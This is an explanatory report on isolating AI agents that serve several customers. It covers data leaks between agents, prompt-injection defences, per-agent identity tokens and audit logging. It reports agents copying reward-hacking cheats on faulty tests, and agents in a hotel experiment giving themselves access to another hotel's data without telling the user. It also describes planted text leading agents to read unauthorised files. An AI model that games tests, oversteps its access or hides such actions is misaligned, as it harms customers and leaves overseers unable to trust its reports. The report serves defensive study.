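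The table ranks the patterns for one model, Qwen3 32B, in one framework, LangGraph, and the ranking is not a general rule. In the larger patterns, GPT-5-mini leaked to added agents in 57% to 66% of tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9% to 12%. In another framework, AutoGen, the hierarchy's rate halved to 25%. One likely reason is that LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, while an AutoGen agent has to repeat a fact in a new message to pass it on. When a fact could reach the added agents only through an intermediary, it reached them in 60% of LangGraph runs and 3% of AutoGen runs.

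Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a program called RECONS that cleans each message before delivery by disguising, rewriting or removing any protected values the recipient may not have. Without cleaning, 96.7% of the forbidden disclosures went through. This figure counts every appearance of a value rather than tasks, so it is not comparable with the percentages above.

| Method | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures that survived |
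|---|---|---|
| Removing every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| A fixed list of permitted fields, whoever the recipient | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS left about as many leaks as blanket removal and kept far more of the information agents needed. But the fixed list did nearly as well, so most of the advantage came from rules about which fields were permitted. Checking the recipient reduced leaks by only about half a percentage point in this test. The comparison is fragile because only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained anything an agent was permitted to pass on.

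RECONS's main weakness was detection, as it failed to detect 95.5% of the disclosures that got through. It let through 23% of values with a recognisable form, such as account numbers, and 56% of facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. At the bank, such a filter would be much better at catching a card number than a sentence about a planned merger. The study separated agents by role within a task, not by customer. The simplest protection between the bank and the retailer is to give their agents no shared state and no way to message each other.

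### Conduct that spreads without an attacker

Agents can pick up bad conduct as well as facts from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

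When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the first-round cheating to a sentence telling agents that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

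Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected it. The reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated throughout. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After the first round, agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours, so the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are stronger evidence of cause. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

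Most of the experiments, including those with networks, used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Vaid, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. They also found that agents based on small open models induced cheating in stronger closed ones.

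Ideas seem to spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief and the goal of spreading it. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more readily than harmful ones, and a short warning in the other agents' instructions made them almost immune. These results may differ from Vaid's partly because a warning given before exposure is easier to arrange than one that has to overturn an accepted example.

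Vaid tested agents working together on a common task, not agents belonging to different tenants, and the bank's agents normally wouldn't see the retailer's code. They could if the coding company kept one library of accepted fixes for all its customers' agents. A shortcut that passed the retailer's weak tests could then appear in the bank's payment code, even without an attacker or a data leak. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

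### Controls on what passes between models

The most restrictive control is a fixed output format. The company could let the summarising model return only a category from a list, a file name and a severity from one to five, and have ordinary software reject anything else. The retailer's false claim about operations would have no field to go in. But the planner would also lose whatever the developer explained in the report, and adding a free-text field for those details would let false claims reach the planner again. Valid fields can still hold wrong values. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can do harm through a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

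Free text that has to be passed on can carry an origin label recording who supplied it and whether anyone verified it. Hu recommends storing the label as structured data attached to the claim, because a model may drop a label written in prose. A summary of several documents should get the label of the least trusted one. The settings tool could then refuse to change the bank's settings based on a claim labelled "retailer". But one stranger's comment can make a whole summary untrusted, so the agent has to ask a person about nearly everything.

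A label that only the model reads is much weaker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful, but not a hard security boundary. Developers have therefore tried to make models themselves separate data from instructions. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four such defences on 1,168 examples. They planted questions in text that a model had to translate, edit or search. A model asked to translate the text, for example, should translate the question without answering it or leaving it out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defences produced different results.

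| Defence | Answered the planted question | Left out text it should have processed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% |

Every defence reduced obedience, but also made the model discard more legitimate text, which a test that counts only successful attacks would miss. In a separate test with 252 tool-using tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but they kept the planted text, which the task required them to process as data, in only 53%, 73% and 67% of cases, respectively. Extra training reduced SecAlign's omissions on an editing task from 53.5% to 16.8%, while obedience stayed below 1%. The planted questions were fixed in advance, so these figures don't show how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts. *ResumeShield*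 (2026) points out that separation through fine-tuning requires the ability to train the model. The coding company can't train models it only rents through a provider's interface.

A system can, however, keep the model that reads untrusted text away from powerful tools. One model reads the bug report and has no tools. Another plans the work and calls the tools, but sees only the checked fields from the report. An instruction in the report can distort a field but can't start a tool call. This arrangement suits routine work but works badly when the right next step depends on what the report says, for example if the developer writes that the real error is described in an attachment.

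Filters can remove suspicious text that the other controls let through. Safin and colleagues added a model call before their reviewer to delete claims of earlier approval. The reviewer then wrongly blocked 7% of legitimate tasks, down from 49%. It also began to approve some unsafe tasks, about 4%, but the policy check stopped them.

Hermon and colleagues give a rule for how strict a filter should be. Let α be the probability that a passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack and C_fid the cost of deleting legitimate text. Deleting the passage is the better choice when

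α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If obeying an attack would do 99 times as much harm as deleting a harmless sentence, the system should delete any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. An agent that makes payments can do more harm by obeying an attack than a translation service can, so a filter set for the translation service is too lenient for the agent.

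The last control is to hold an agent's writes until software or a person has checked them. The agent only proposes a change, and a separate process with its own permissions applies it. This gives the operator one place to compare every proposed action with a policy, and it doesn't depend on recognising bad text early in the chain.

### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub combined most of these controls in Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents as automated jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood*, from March 2026, assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. In an ordinary GitHub job, all components trust each other, but Agentic Workflows divides the job into three layers, each meant to limit the damage when a layer above it fails.

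The lowest layer, the substrate, consists of the virtual machine, the containers and the network controls. The agent works in its own container and can reach only internet addresses on an allowlist. Separate containers hold the credentials for models and tools, as credential proxies do. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this separation holds even if an attacker controls all the code in the agent's container, but not if there is a flaw in the kernel, the container software or the firewall. The document treats side channels as out of scope.

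The configuration layer sets which components exist, what they may connect to and which credentials each one gets. Before a job runs, a compiler checks the developer's description of it. In strict mode, the compiler rejects wildcard network rules and write permissions for the agent. This layer can't detect whether an agent is using a permitted connection for the right purpose.

The planning layer divides the work into stages. Software first removes links to unlisted sites from the text that started the job and disables its markup. While the agent works, it can read from GitHub but can't change anything there. Its proposed issues, comments and code changes go into a buffer. When it finishes, software checks that each change is of a permitted type, enforces a limit such as three code proposals per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A separate job then uses a model to look for leaks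 and malicious code. Other jobs, each with narrow write permissions, apply the changes only if that check passes.

| Layer | Restriction | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The agent runs in a container | Many coding agents expect the whole machine and break, so GitHub gives them controlled access to the host's programs |
| Substrate | Only listed addresses are reachable | The agent can't consult a useful site that nobody listed |
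| Configuration | Tools and permissions are fixed in advance | The agent can't pick up another tool when a task turns out differently |
| Planning | In public repositories, the agent sees only content from owners, members and collaborators by default | It can't look up strangers' bug reports unless a maintainer approves them or relaxes the setting |
| Planning | Writes wait until the agent has finished | It can't publish a change, read the reviewers' comments and revise it in the same run |
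| Planning | A threat verdict blocks all writes | One false alarm discards the whole run's output |

The filter on authors acts as an origin label that software enforces, but it has a serious drawback for some projects. Cline's issue agent was meant to answer strangers, so a maintainer who wanted that service would have to relax the filter. The write stage would then matter more. An agent limited to posting a few comments could still post a misleading one, but it couldn't alter a shared cache through the buffer.

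Two of the checks have weaknesses. The model that searches for threats is by default the same kind of model as the agent it checks, so it may overlook the same things. It also has to read text that the agent wrote, which could contain instructions that it follows. GitHub lets developers add conventional security scanners, which don't follow instructions. The software that removes secrets from files looks only for exact values, and rewritten keys get past such filters.

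GitHub describes the design but doesn't report how many attacks it stops. The strongest protection comes from withholding permissions from the agent. This would have kept the retailer's false claim from affecting other customers' settings, because the list of permitted writes would not include changing them. It would not stop a subtly harmful code change in a repository where the agent may propose changes. If the checks miss that change, the remaining safeguard is the human reviewer, who may be relying on the agent's own summary of the code.

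## Giving each agent its own identity

To withhold a permission from one agent, a service must be able to tell that agent's requests from everyone else's. Many companies make this impossible by letting all their agents log in with one service account, an account for programs instead of people.

### What a shared account hides

Suppose the coding company runs three agents for the bank: a planner that breaks the work into steps, a worker that writes the code and a reviewer that reads the result. All three use the same account on the repository service. The account needs every permission that any of them needs, so the reviewer can change code even though it only has to read it. If an attacker takes over the worker, the company can't block the worker's access without also blocking the other two. The repository's history lists all three agents under one name, so it doesn't show which agent made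 a harmful change. If the company also uses the account for the retailer, these problems can spread from one customer to the other.

Some people let an agent use their login instead of giving it a separate identity. NIST's *Back to the Future* calls this common and warns that it weakens accountability, because the service can't tell the person from the agent. This matters most for payments and health records, where a company may have to prove who approved something. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's account causes the same problem, even if no one shares a password.

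A per-agent identity is a verifiable identity issued to one agent, or to a single run of that agent, and is separate from those of its user and other agents. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends a distinct identity for every agent.

### Five things that need names

When the planner opens the bank's repository, the service may need to identify which program is running, which copy of it, and for which user, tenant and task.

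| What needs a name | Example | Typical lifetime | What the operator can do with a separate name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Version 12 of the planner | Weeks | Block a version that has a flaw |
| Running instance | Run 8841 | Minutes | Stop one hijacked run |
| User | A payments developer | Years | Remove the access of someone who leaves |
| Tenant | The bank | The length of the contract | Keep the run out of other customers' data |
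| Task | Repair the card form | Hours | Withdraw one job's authority from every agent working on it |

If the company used only the user's name, it couldn't stop a hijacked agent without locking out the developer. If it used only the program's name, the bank's planner and the retailer's would look identical. One long name combining all five would change with every run, and a rule such as "no planner may publish a release" would have to match part of a name.

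OpenAI also recommends building an agent's identity from several parts: a list of its software components, an identity for the running program, a task identifier and often client and session identifiers. OpenAI doesn't include the tenant, so a company that serves several customers has to add it.

### From a running program to an accepted request

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use existing standards to give each agent its own identity. Its six authors work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software.

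The process starts with attestation: the platform that launched the planner supplies evidence of what is running and where. The planner can't simply state its own name, because a hijacked agent could give another agent's. The evidence may include the software's fingerprint and settings, the machine it runs on and the customer the platform started it for. For a riskier agent, the company may want several independent kinds of evidence, including some from a security chip.

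An issuer then checks the evidence against its rules and gives the planner a short-lived identity. Many companies use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open specification for naming programs. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, which is the set of programs whose names one authority controls, and a path that identifies the program. The issuer can put this name in a signed certificate that ties it to a private key. The planner proves the name is its own by signing data with that key. SPIFFE also offers a simpler token, but anyone who has a copy can use it.

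Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials. This is hard to guarantee if the agent has a shell, because the platform may not distinguish the agent's own software from a command that the model chose. Zenity's test agent obtained its role's credentials from inside a microVM in a similar way. A credential proxy outside the runner can hold the credentials instead.

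Next, the planner exchanges its identity for a token that the repository service accepts. The developer has already logged in through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The planner sends the issuer one token that represents the developer and another that represents itself. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the developer, so the service can't detect that an agent is involved. With delegation, the token identifies both and shows that the planner is acting for the developer. The issuer's settings determine which kind it returns. The issuer should also verify the requester's identity, because otherwise a thief could exchange one stolen token for others.

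The fields in a token are called claims. A delegated token for the planner might contain these, with the values simplified:

| Claim | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Coding company's issuer | Who issued the token |
| sub | developer-417 | The user whose authority the agent is using |
| act.sub | planner/run-8841 | The agent that is acting |
| client_id | coding-assistant | The registered application |
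| tenant | bank | The customer whose data the token opens |
| task | repair-2093 | The job that the user started |
| aud | repository-service | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | payments: read, propose | What the agent may do |
| exp | 10:05 | When the token expires |
| cnf | Fingerprint of a public key | The key that the sender must prove it holds |

The tenant and task claims are the coding company's own additions. The others have standard names, but specialists disagree on how to use some of them. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in client_id and the user's in sub. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) uses client_id for the registered application and act.sub for the agent, as in the table. The second arrangement suits the coding company better because its planner, worker and reviewer all belong to one application, so a service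 that reads only client_id couldn't tell them apart.

Finally, the repository service verifies the issuer's signature and the expiry time, and confirms that the token is meant for it. If the token is bound to a key, the service also checks that the sender holds the matching private key, usually by verifying a signature made for that request. This protection is easy to lose when the token is exchanged for a new one. McGuinness points out in *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* that if the issuer drops the cnf claim from the new token, the service can no longer enforce the restriction.

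The service then has to check both identities. The developer must have access to the payments repository, the planner must have permission for this kind of work, and the repository must belong to the bank. If the service allowed a request when only one of them had permission, naming both would increase the planner's authority instead of limiting it.

An agent can identify itself with a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, but a gateway usually ends that connection and opens a new one to the service, which then sees the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A signature attached to the request itself can pass through the gateway, so it suits systems where many tenants' agents share a gateway. The service must then reject repeated requests, because an attacker could record a signed request and resend it.

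### A chain in which permissions can only shrink

The planner often passes part of its job to the worker, which then needs a token of its own. Let U be the developer's permissions, P the most that any planner may do, and T the permissions for this task. The planner receives only the permissions that appear in all three sets:

A₁ = U ∩ P ∩ T.

Let W be the most that any worker may do and S the permissions for the worker's part of the task. The worker receives

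A₂ = A₁ ∩ W ∩ S.

Each step can remove permissions but not add any, so A₂ can't contain anything that was missing from A₁ or U.

| Permission | Developer | Planner | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payments code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose a change to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the payments team's bug reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the fraud team's code | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a release | Yes | No | No |

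This developer also helps the fraud team, but the task concerns only payments, so T removes access to the fraud team's code. P removes the right to publish releases, which no planner has. The worker doesn't need the bug reports for its part of the job. If the worker follows a planted comment in the payments code and tries to fetch the fraud team's code, the repository service refuses the request. The worker can't get access through the planner either, because the planner can't pass on a permission it lacks.

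Sometimes the job does require the fraud team's code, and the developer can then approve an extension. Kasselman and colleagues require the issuer to record that approval and grant new access, because they don't accept a click on "allow" in the agent's own window as authorisation. They suggest sending the request to the developer's phone through an existing protocol, though they note that it doesn't fit approvals in the middle of a task very well.

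The token exchange standard lets an issuer return a token with narrower permissions but doesn't require it, so the issuer's own policy has to. A token can also list earlier agents in the chain, although a service should not use that list to decide on access. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the path through several exchanges, and they propose six formats for doing so.

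Agents can also skip the exchange. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, Karthik Rampalli described worker agents that use their planner's credentials instead. Every request then appears to come from the planner, so the service can't apply the worker's narrower limits. Key-bound tokens make this harder as long as the planner doesn't share its private key.

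Tools should not pass on an agent's token either. If a tool consists of several small services, any of them could leak the token, and a thief could then use it for a different request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the agent's token for a transaction token, which covers a single operation with fixed details. A token for a $100 payment, for instance, would not work for a $1,000 one.

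Revocation is harder in a chain of agents. Jones et al. explain that exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the planner's token may not affect the token that the worker already has. OpenAI says that stopping a task and revoking its authority are separate operations, so an operator has to do both.

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) proposes revocation at four levels: one token, one agent, one task or a whole delegation chain. The design is meant to spread a revocation in under 30 seconds, but Artis reports no tests of it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a framework that also lets services subscribe to notices about revoked sessions and suspicious activity. A service that has not subscribed may accept the worker's token until it expires.

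### Sessions and users on AWS

An agent with its own identity can still serve the wrong person if the application calling it mixes up sessions. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* describes this risk for AgentCore agents that customers run on virtual machines in their own AWS accounts instead of in microVMs. Each session has its own virtual machine, and the application supplies a session identifier when it calls an agent. AgentCore checks that the caller may use that agent and that the identifier has the right format, but it doesn't check that the session belongs to the caller.

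The coding company's web application might call AgentCore for all customers under a single principal, AWS's term for an identity that can hold permissions. If the application accepts session identifiers from users' browsers, someone at the retailer could enter a bank developer's session by submitting its identifier. The call would reach AgentCore as an ordinary one from the coding company. The attacker would still need to learn the identifier, perhaps from a log or a shared link.

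AWS leaves customers to prevent this. The application should record which sessions belong to which user, look up the session identifier after the user logs in, and never accept an identifier directly from the browser.

For high-security tenants, AWS recommends a separate principal for each user or group of tenants and calls this the strongest control. But by AWS's own description, it grants permission to call an agent, not to enter a particular session, so two principals that are allowed to call the same agent could presumably still use each other's session identifiers. AWS advises customers to watch their logs for a principal that enters a session created by another. The coding company can close this gap by deploying the agent separately for each customer and letting each customer's principal call only that deployment, though with 40 customers it would have 40 deployments to update.

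Separate identities also give little protection when agents share a session. AWS warns that agents on the same virtual machine are not isolated from each other, even in containers. If the planner and the worker run on one machine, a hijacked worker may be able to steal the planner's credentials. To keep the worker to its narrower permissions, the company has to run the two agents in separate sessions.

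### Standards and drafts in late 2026

The basic methods are established, but most of the rules written specifically for agents are still drafts.

| Work | Organisation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF | Standard since 2012 |
| Token exchange | IETF | Standard since 2020 |
| SPIFFE | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Published specification in wide use; not an IETF standard |
| Credentials for workloads | IETF | Draft; in the working group's final review in July 2026 |
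| Transaction tokens | IETF | Working group draft |
| Guide to identity for agents | IETF | Working group draft; adopted by September 2026 |
| Formats for delegation chains | Individual authors | Proposals submitted to the IETF |
| Rules for approvals and MCP tools | OpenID Foundation | Working group drafts since June 2026 |
| Demonstration of agent identity | NIST | Planned |

The guide in the table is the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, which the IETF's workload identity group has adopted under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the proposal, not that it has approved the contents.

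Lombardo argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the main gap is in how standards are combined, not a lack of standards. Several participants at IETF meetings were less sure that a guide for workloads fits every agent. One opposed adopting it in July because it blurred definitions. Another asked whether an agent that has only an application name and a password counts as a workload. This uncertainty affects the coding company less than someone running an agent on a laptop, where no platform may be able to attest to what is running.

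The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a white paper on agent identity in 2025. In June 2026, it announced two drafts from its authorisation group (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers requests that a policy can't allow until a condition is met, such as a person's approval, and the other covers permission to use MCP tools. The drafts complement identity standards by helping a service decide what an identified agent may do.

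In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a NIST talk, reports over 600 responses and describes the project as planned. According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more. Companies don't yet have a finished NIST design to follow.

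Delegation between companies is the least settled area. In the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, a speaker said that existing frameworks can support agents within one organisation. But when a bank's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, each company may have its own credential issuer, and the companies need to agree on what a permission means. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (August 2026) describes this problem but does not specify a solution.

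### Costs and limits

With per-agent identity, a company that runs 20,000 tasks a day would issue 7.3 million run identities a year. Software issues these and they soon expire, so nobody has to manage them by hand, but people do have to maintain the rules. If the coding company wrote a separate set of rules for each combination of three kinds of agent and 40 customers, it would have 120 sets. Three sets might be enough if the rules took the customer from the tenant claim.

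Keeping track of the agents behind the names is harder. In *Securing Agent Identities*, Borah (2026) warns about agents that stay active after their purpose has ended and have no owner to notice when they misbehave. The remedy is to record an owner for every agent when somebody creates it, and to regularly remove agents that nobody needs. Borah works for a company that sells agent security products, but this remedy doesn't require one. The issuer also becomes a critical system. If it stops working, agents can't get new tokens, and an attacker who controls it can give any program any name.

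Detailed identities can expose private information too. A token that names the developer, the customer and the task could reveal to an outside service that a particular person at the bank is working on a merger. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping personal information in tokens to a minimum. Where possible, they also prefer opaque tokens, which look like random text, so the service has to query the issuer to interpret them. The service then receives only the information it needs, but each query reveals to the issuer that the service is checking that token. Some of the chain formats proposed by Prasad and colleagues hide earlier agents from the receiving service, which protects privacy but leaves the service with less to check.

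Many older systems can't read these tokens. A database may accept only a username and password, so every agent's request reaches it under the same account. A credential proxy can check each agent's identity first, but it also has to enforce the agents' different permissions because the database can't tell them apart. Giving each tenant its own database account would at least preserve the boundary between tenants. Companies that run consumer websites have even less control, because they may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's login. NIST reports that work on separate login methods for consumers' agents is at an early stage.

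A correctly identified agent can also be misled. Attestation covers the software the platform started, not the text the agent has read since. After reading a malicious bug report, the planner still has the same code, key and name, so it passes every identity check. Borah similarly argues that a compromised agent's valid credentials make its actions look authorised to conventional defences. In the chain from planner to worker, a misled worker could still propose a harmful change to the payments code, although it couldn't read the fraud team's code or publish a release.

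How much this protects tenants depends on who sets the limits for each task. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how a request in ordinary language becomes a list of permissions. In Artis's design, the agent or program that assigns the work requests the permissions, and the issuer checks only that they fall within the application's maximum. If a language model makes that request, planted text can lead it to request every permission up to the maximum. The coding company can let its planner suggest which files a worker needs, but the tenant in the token has to come from the developer's login.

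## Gaps in the audit record

When an agent does harm, the company running it has to find out what happened. Giving every agent its own identity helps only if someone records that identity. An audit record is a log entry meant to show who did what, for whom and under what authority.

Suppose a bank developer who also helps the fraud team asks the coding agent to repair the card form. The coding company hasn't yet limited its agents' permissions to one task. A sentence planted in a bug report leads the agent to open a fraud case file and copy part of it into its proposed code change. A week later, the fraud team finds its case notes in the payments repository. An investigator then has eight questions to answer.

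| Question | Answer in this case | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tenant? | The bank | Warning the wrong customer |
| Which user? | A payments developer | Questioning the wrong person |
| Which agent? | One run of the planner | Assuming that the developer opened the file |
| Which model version? | The backup model, because the main one was down | Testing the main model and finding nothing wrong |
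| Which input? | The developer's request and the bug report | Treating an attack as an accident |
| Which tool call? | A request to read one case file | Assuming that the text came from somewhere else |
| Which data? | Four pages of case notes | Overestimating or underestimating the leak |
| Which permission? | The developer's access to the fraud project | Looking for a broken access check when the check worked |

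### How the answers go missing

Audit records are often missing because nobody turned logging on. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, can save the full text of each request and answer, but this is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. When turned on, this log covers only calls through one of Bedrock's endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests, and omits calls through another endpoint, bedrock-mantle.

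A separate service, CloudTrail, records requests to AWS itself. By default it records most calls to models, but it records calls to Bedrock's agents only if the customer turns this on and pays extra, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. The sample entry for a model call gives the caller, the time and the model, but not the prompt. With the default settings, an investigator might learn which role called which model, and when, but not what the model read or wrote.

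Even when events are logged, shared accounts make them harder to connect. AWS's security blog traces an attack from a refused attempt to create a user at 15:53 to the unauthorised use of a model at 17:25. The same role, the same internet address and one other recurring value connected the events. If the coding company ran all its customers' agents under one role and behind one gateway, every customer's entries would show the same role and address, so neither would help pick out the events of one attack.

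A log can also identify the right user without showing that an agent acted. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that follows instructions on a web page and uses an employee's token to export a customer list at 2 a.m. Every system involved logs this as an ordinary export by that employee.

Bedrock's own log has a similar gap. It automatically records the calling role and the session name, but it has no separate field for the person the role is acting for. A company can add the user, tenant and task as optional tags, which AWS stores as supplied. The model gateway should write these tags, since a hijacked agent could write false ones.

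According to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*, CloudTrail records the user's ID in a separate field if a company uses AWS's system for passing on users' identities. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026), published on 1 December, shows a CloudTrail record that also names the agent, its session and the laptop it ran on. Steele's program looks for variables that coding agents set when they start a tool, and a server then puts the result in a signed token for AWS. A new macOS feature lets the server verify that the result came from an unaltered copy of the program.

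Steele's method is a demonstration, and its code was written by AI and not closely reviewed. A malicious agent could start a tool without those variables, so a record that names no agent doesn't prove that a person acted. AWS is also adding agent identities to its own products. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS previewed per-agent identities in December.

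When an ephemeral runner is destroyed, its log may disappear with it. Copying the log out at the end of the job is risky because a hijacked job can delete the files or crash the machine first. The runner should instead send each entry to outside storage immediately, using a login that can add entries but not read, change or delete them. If the entries are numbered, a gap shows that some are missing, and the lack of a closing entry shows that the log stopped early. The platform that creates runners should also record when it started and destroyed each one.

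A hijacked runner can still send false entries. Logs from the gateway and the tool server are better evidence because the agent's code can't alter them, but each covers only part of the event.

| Log | What it usually contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Web application | The tenant, the user and the task | What the agent did |
| Model provider | The prompt, the answer and the model | The coding company's customer, and whether anything executed the tool call |
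| Tool server | The arguments, the result and the credential | The text that led to the call |
| Repository service | The account and the code change | The task and the other files the agent read |

A company that logs only model calls may miss some actions. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in part of AgentCore that let a logged-in user run an agent's tools without calling the model, so a log of model calls would not have included those actions.

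### When the evidence points to the victim

A detailed log can still attribute actions to the wrong agent. In the 373-trial hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, the tool server used a session file to determine which hotel each agent was working for, and all the files were in one folder. Some agents called the server with a file from another trial. The server recorded those calls under that other trial, so one Claude agent that had leaked nothing appeared to have obeyed a planted instruction. The team found the error by checking when the calls were made. Each trial ran once and lasted only minutes, so a call outside those minutes had to come from a different agent.

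The bank could face the same problem if the retailer's agent obtained a bank developer's token. The log would name the developer, so the coding company might lock out the victim while the attacker kept working. Baig and colleagues believe most production logs have this weakness, although they examined only their own.

A log therefore has to record the credential's owner separately from the program that presented it. The program's identity should come from something another agent can't copy, such as the runner's connection or a private key that never leaves the machine. If a credential issued to run 8841 arrives from run 9017's machine, the mismatch alone is a warning.

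A credential's name may also reveal little about what it allowed. Twelve agents in the experiment gave themselves access to another hotel. Five wrote a new session file, and seven changed the hotel inside the file they already had. The team's first detector looked for unfamiliar files and found only the five new ones. The team found all 12 cases by checking the server's log of which hotel was in force at each call. None of the 12 agents mentioned the change in its answer to the user.

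An earlier version of the server's log listed only the main table in each query. If a query joined reservations to guest records, the log showed only a read of reservations, even though the join could expose another hotel's guests. The log now lists every table but still omits the filters, so if a user is allowed to see three hotels and the agent reads the wrong one, the entry looks the same as a correct one.

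A lack of refused calls is weak evidence that agents would not attempt cross-tenant access. When Baig and colleagues removed the hotel parameter from the MCP tool, agents could no longer name another hotel in a valid call, so the log showed no attempts whether or not an agent would have made one.

### A usable record

The record below describes the agent opening the fraud file. The tool gateway, a checkpoint in front of the tools, writes it by combining its own data with details from other components. The values are invented and simplified.

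| Field | Completed example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Trace 7c1e, record 6, caused by record 5 | Tool gateway |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Tool gateway's clock |
| Tenant | Bank | Signed token |
| User | developer-417 | Signed token |
| Agent | Planner, version 12, run-8841 | Platform that started the runner |
| Credential | Token 55d0, issued to run-8841; key matched | Tool gateway's check |
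| Task | repair-2093, payments repository | Web application |
| Model | Backup model, exact version, provider's request number | Model gateway |
| Input | Stored copy 31b; includes bug report 311, written by an outsider | Model gateway |
| Tool call | Read file, fraud case 58 | Tool gateway |
| Data | Four pages owned by the bank's fraud team; stored copy 31c | Tool server |
| Permission | Allowed by developer-417's fraud role; tenant filter was "bank" | Access check |
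| Outcome | File returned to the agent | Tool server |

An investigator can see from this record that the tenant check worked and the developer was allowed to access the file, but that the task concerned only payments. The input field shows that an outsider's bug report was in the model's context, so the investigator would next read the stored copy of that report. A log containing only the user, the time and the file would have made the developer look responsible.

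The permission field should name the rule behind the decision, since "allowed" alone doesn't show what to fix. Logs can easily omit this detail. For example, AWS warns that when several of its guardrails (checks on a model's inputs and outputs) assess the same call, CloudTrail lists their findings without showing which guardrail produced each one.

### Connecting and protecting the records

The web application can create a random trace identifier when the developer starts a task. Every component then includes this identifier in its log entries, together with the number of the entry that caused the current one. An investigator can follow these links from the proposed code change back to the file read, the model call and the bug report.

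Timestamps are a poor substitute for a shared request ID when matching log entries, because clocks differ and many agents work at once. CloudTrail's entries also come in no particular order. When a model streams its answer, AWS logs a second entry with the length of the finished answer and the ID of the original request. Someone who overlooked that ID could count one call as two.

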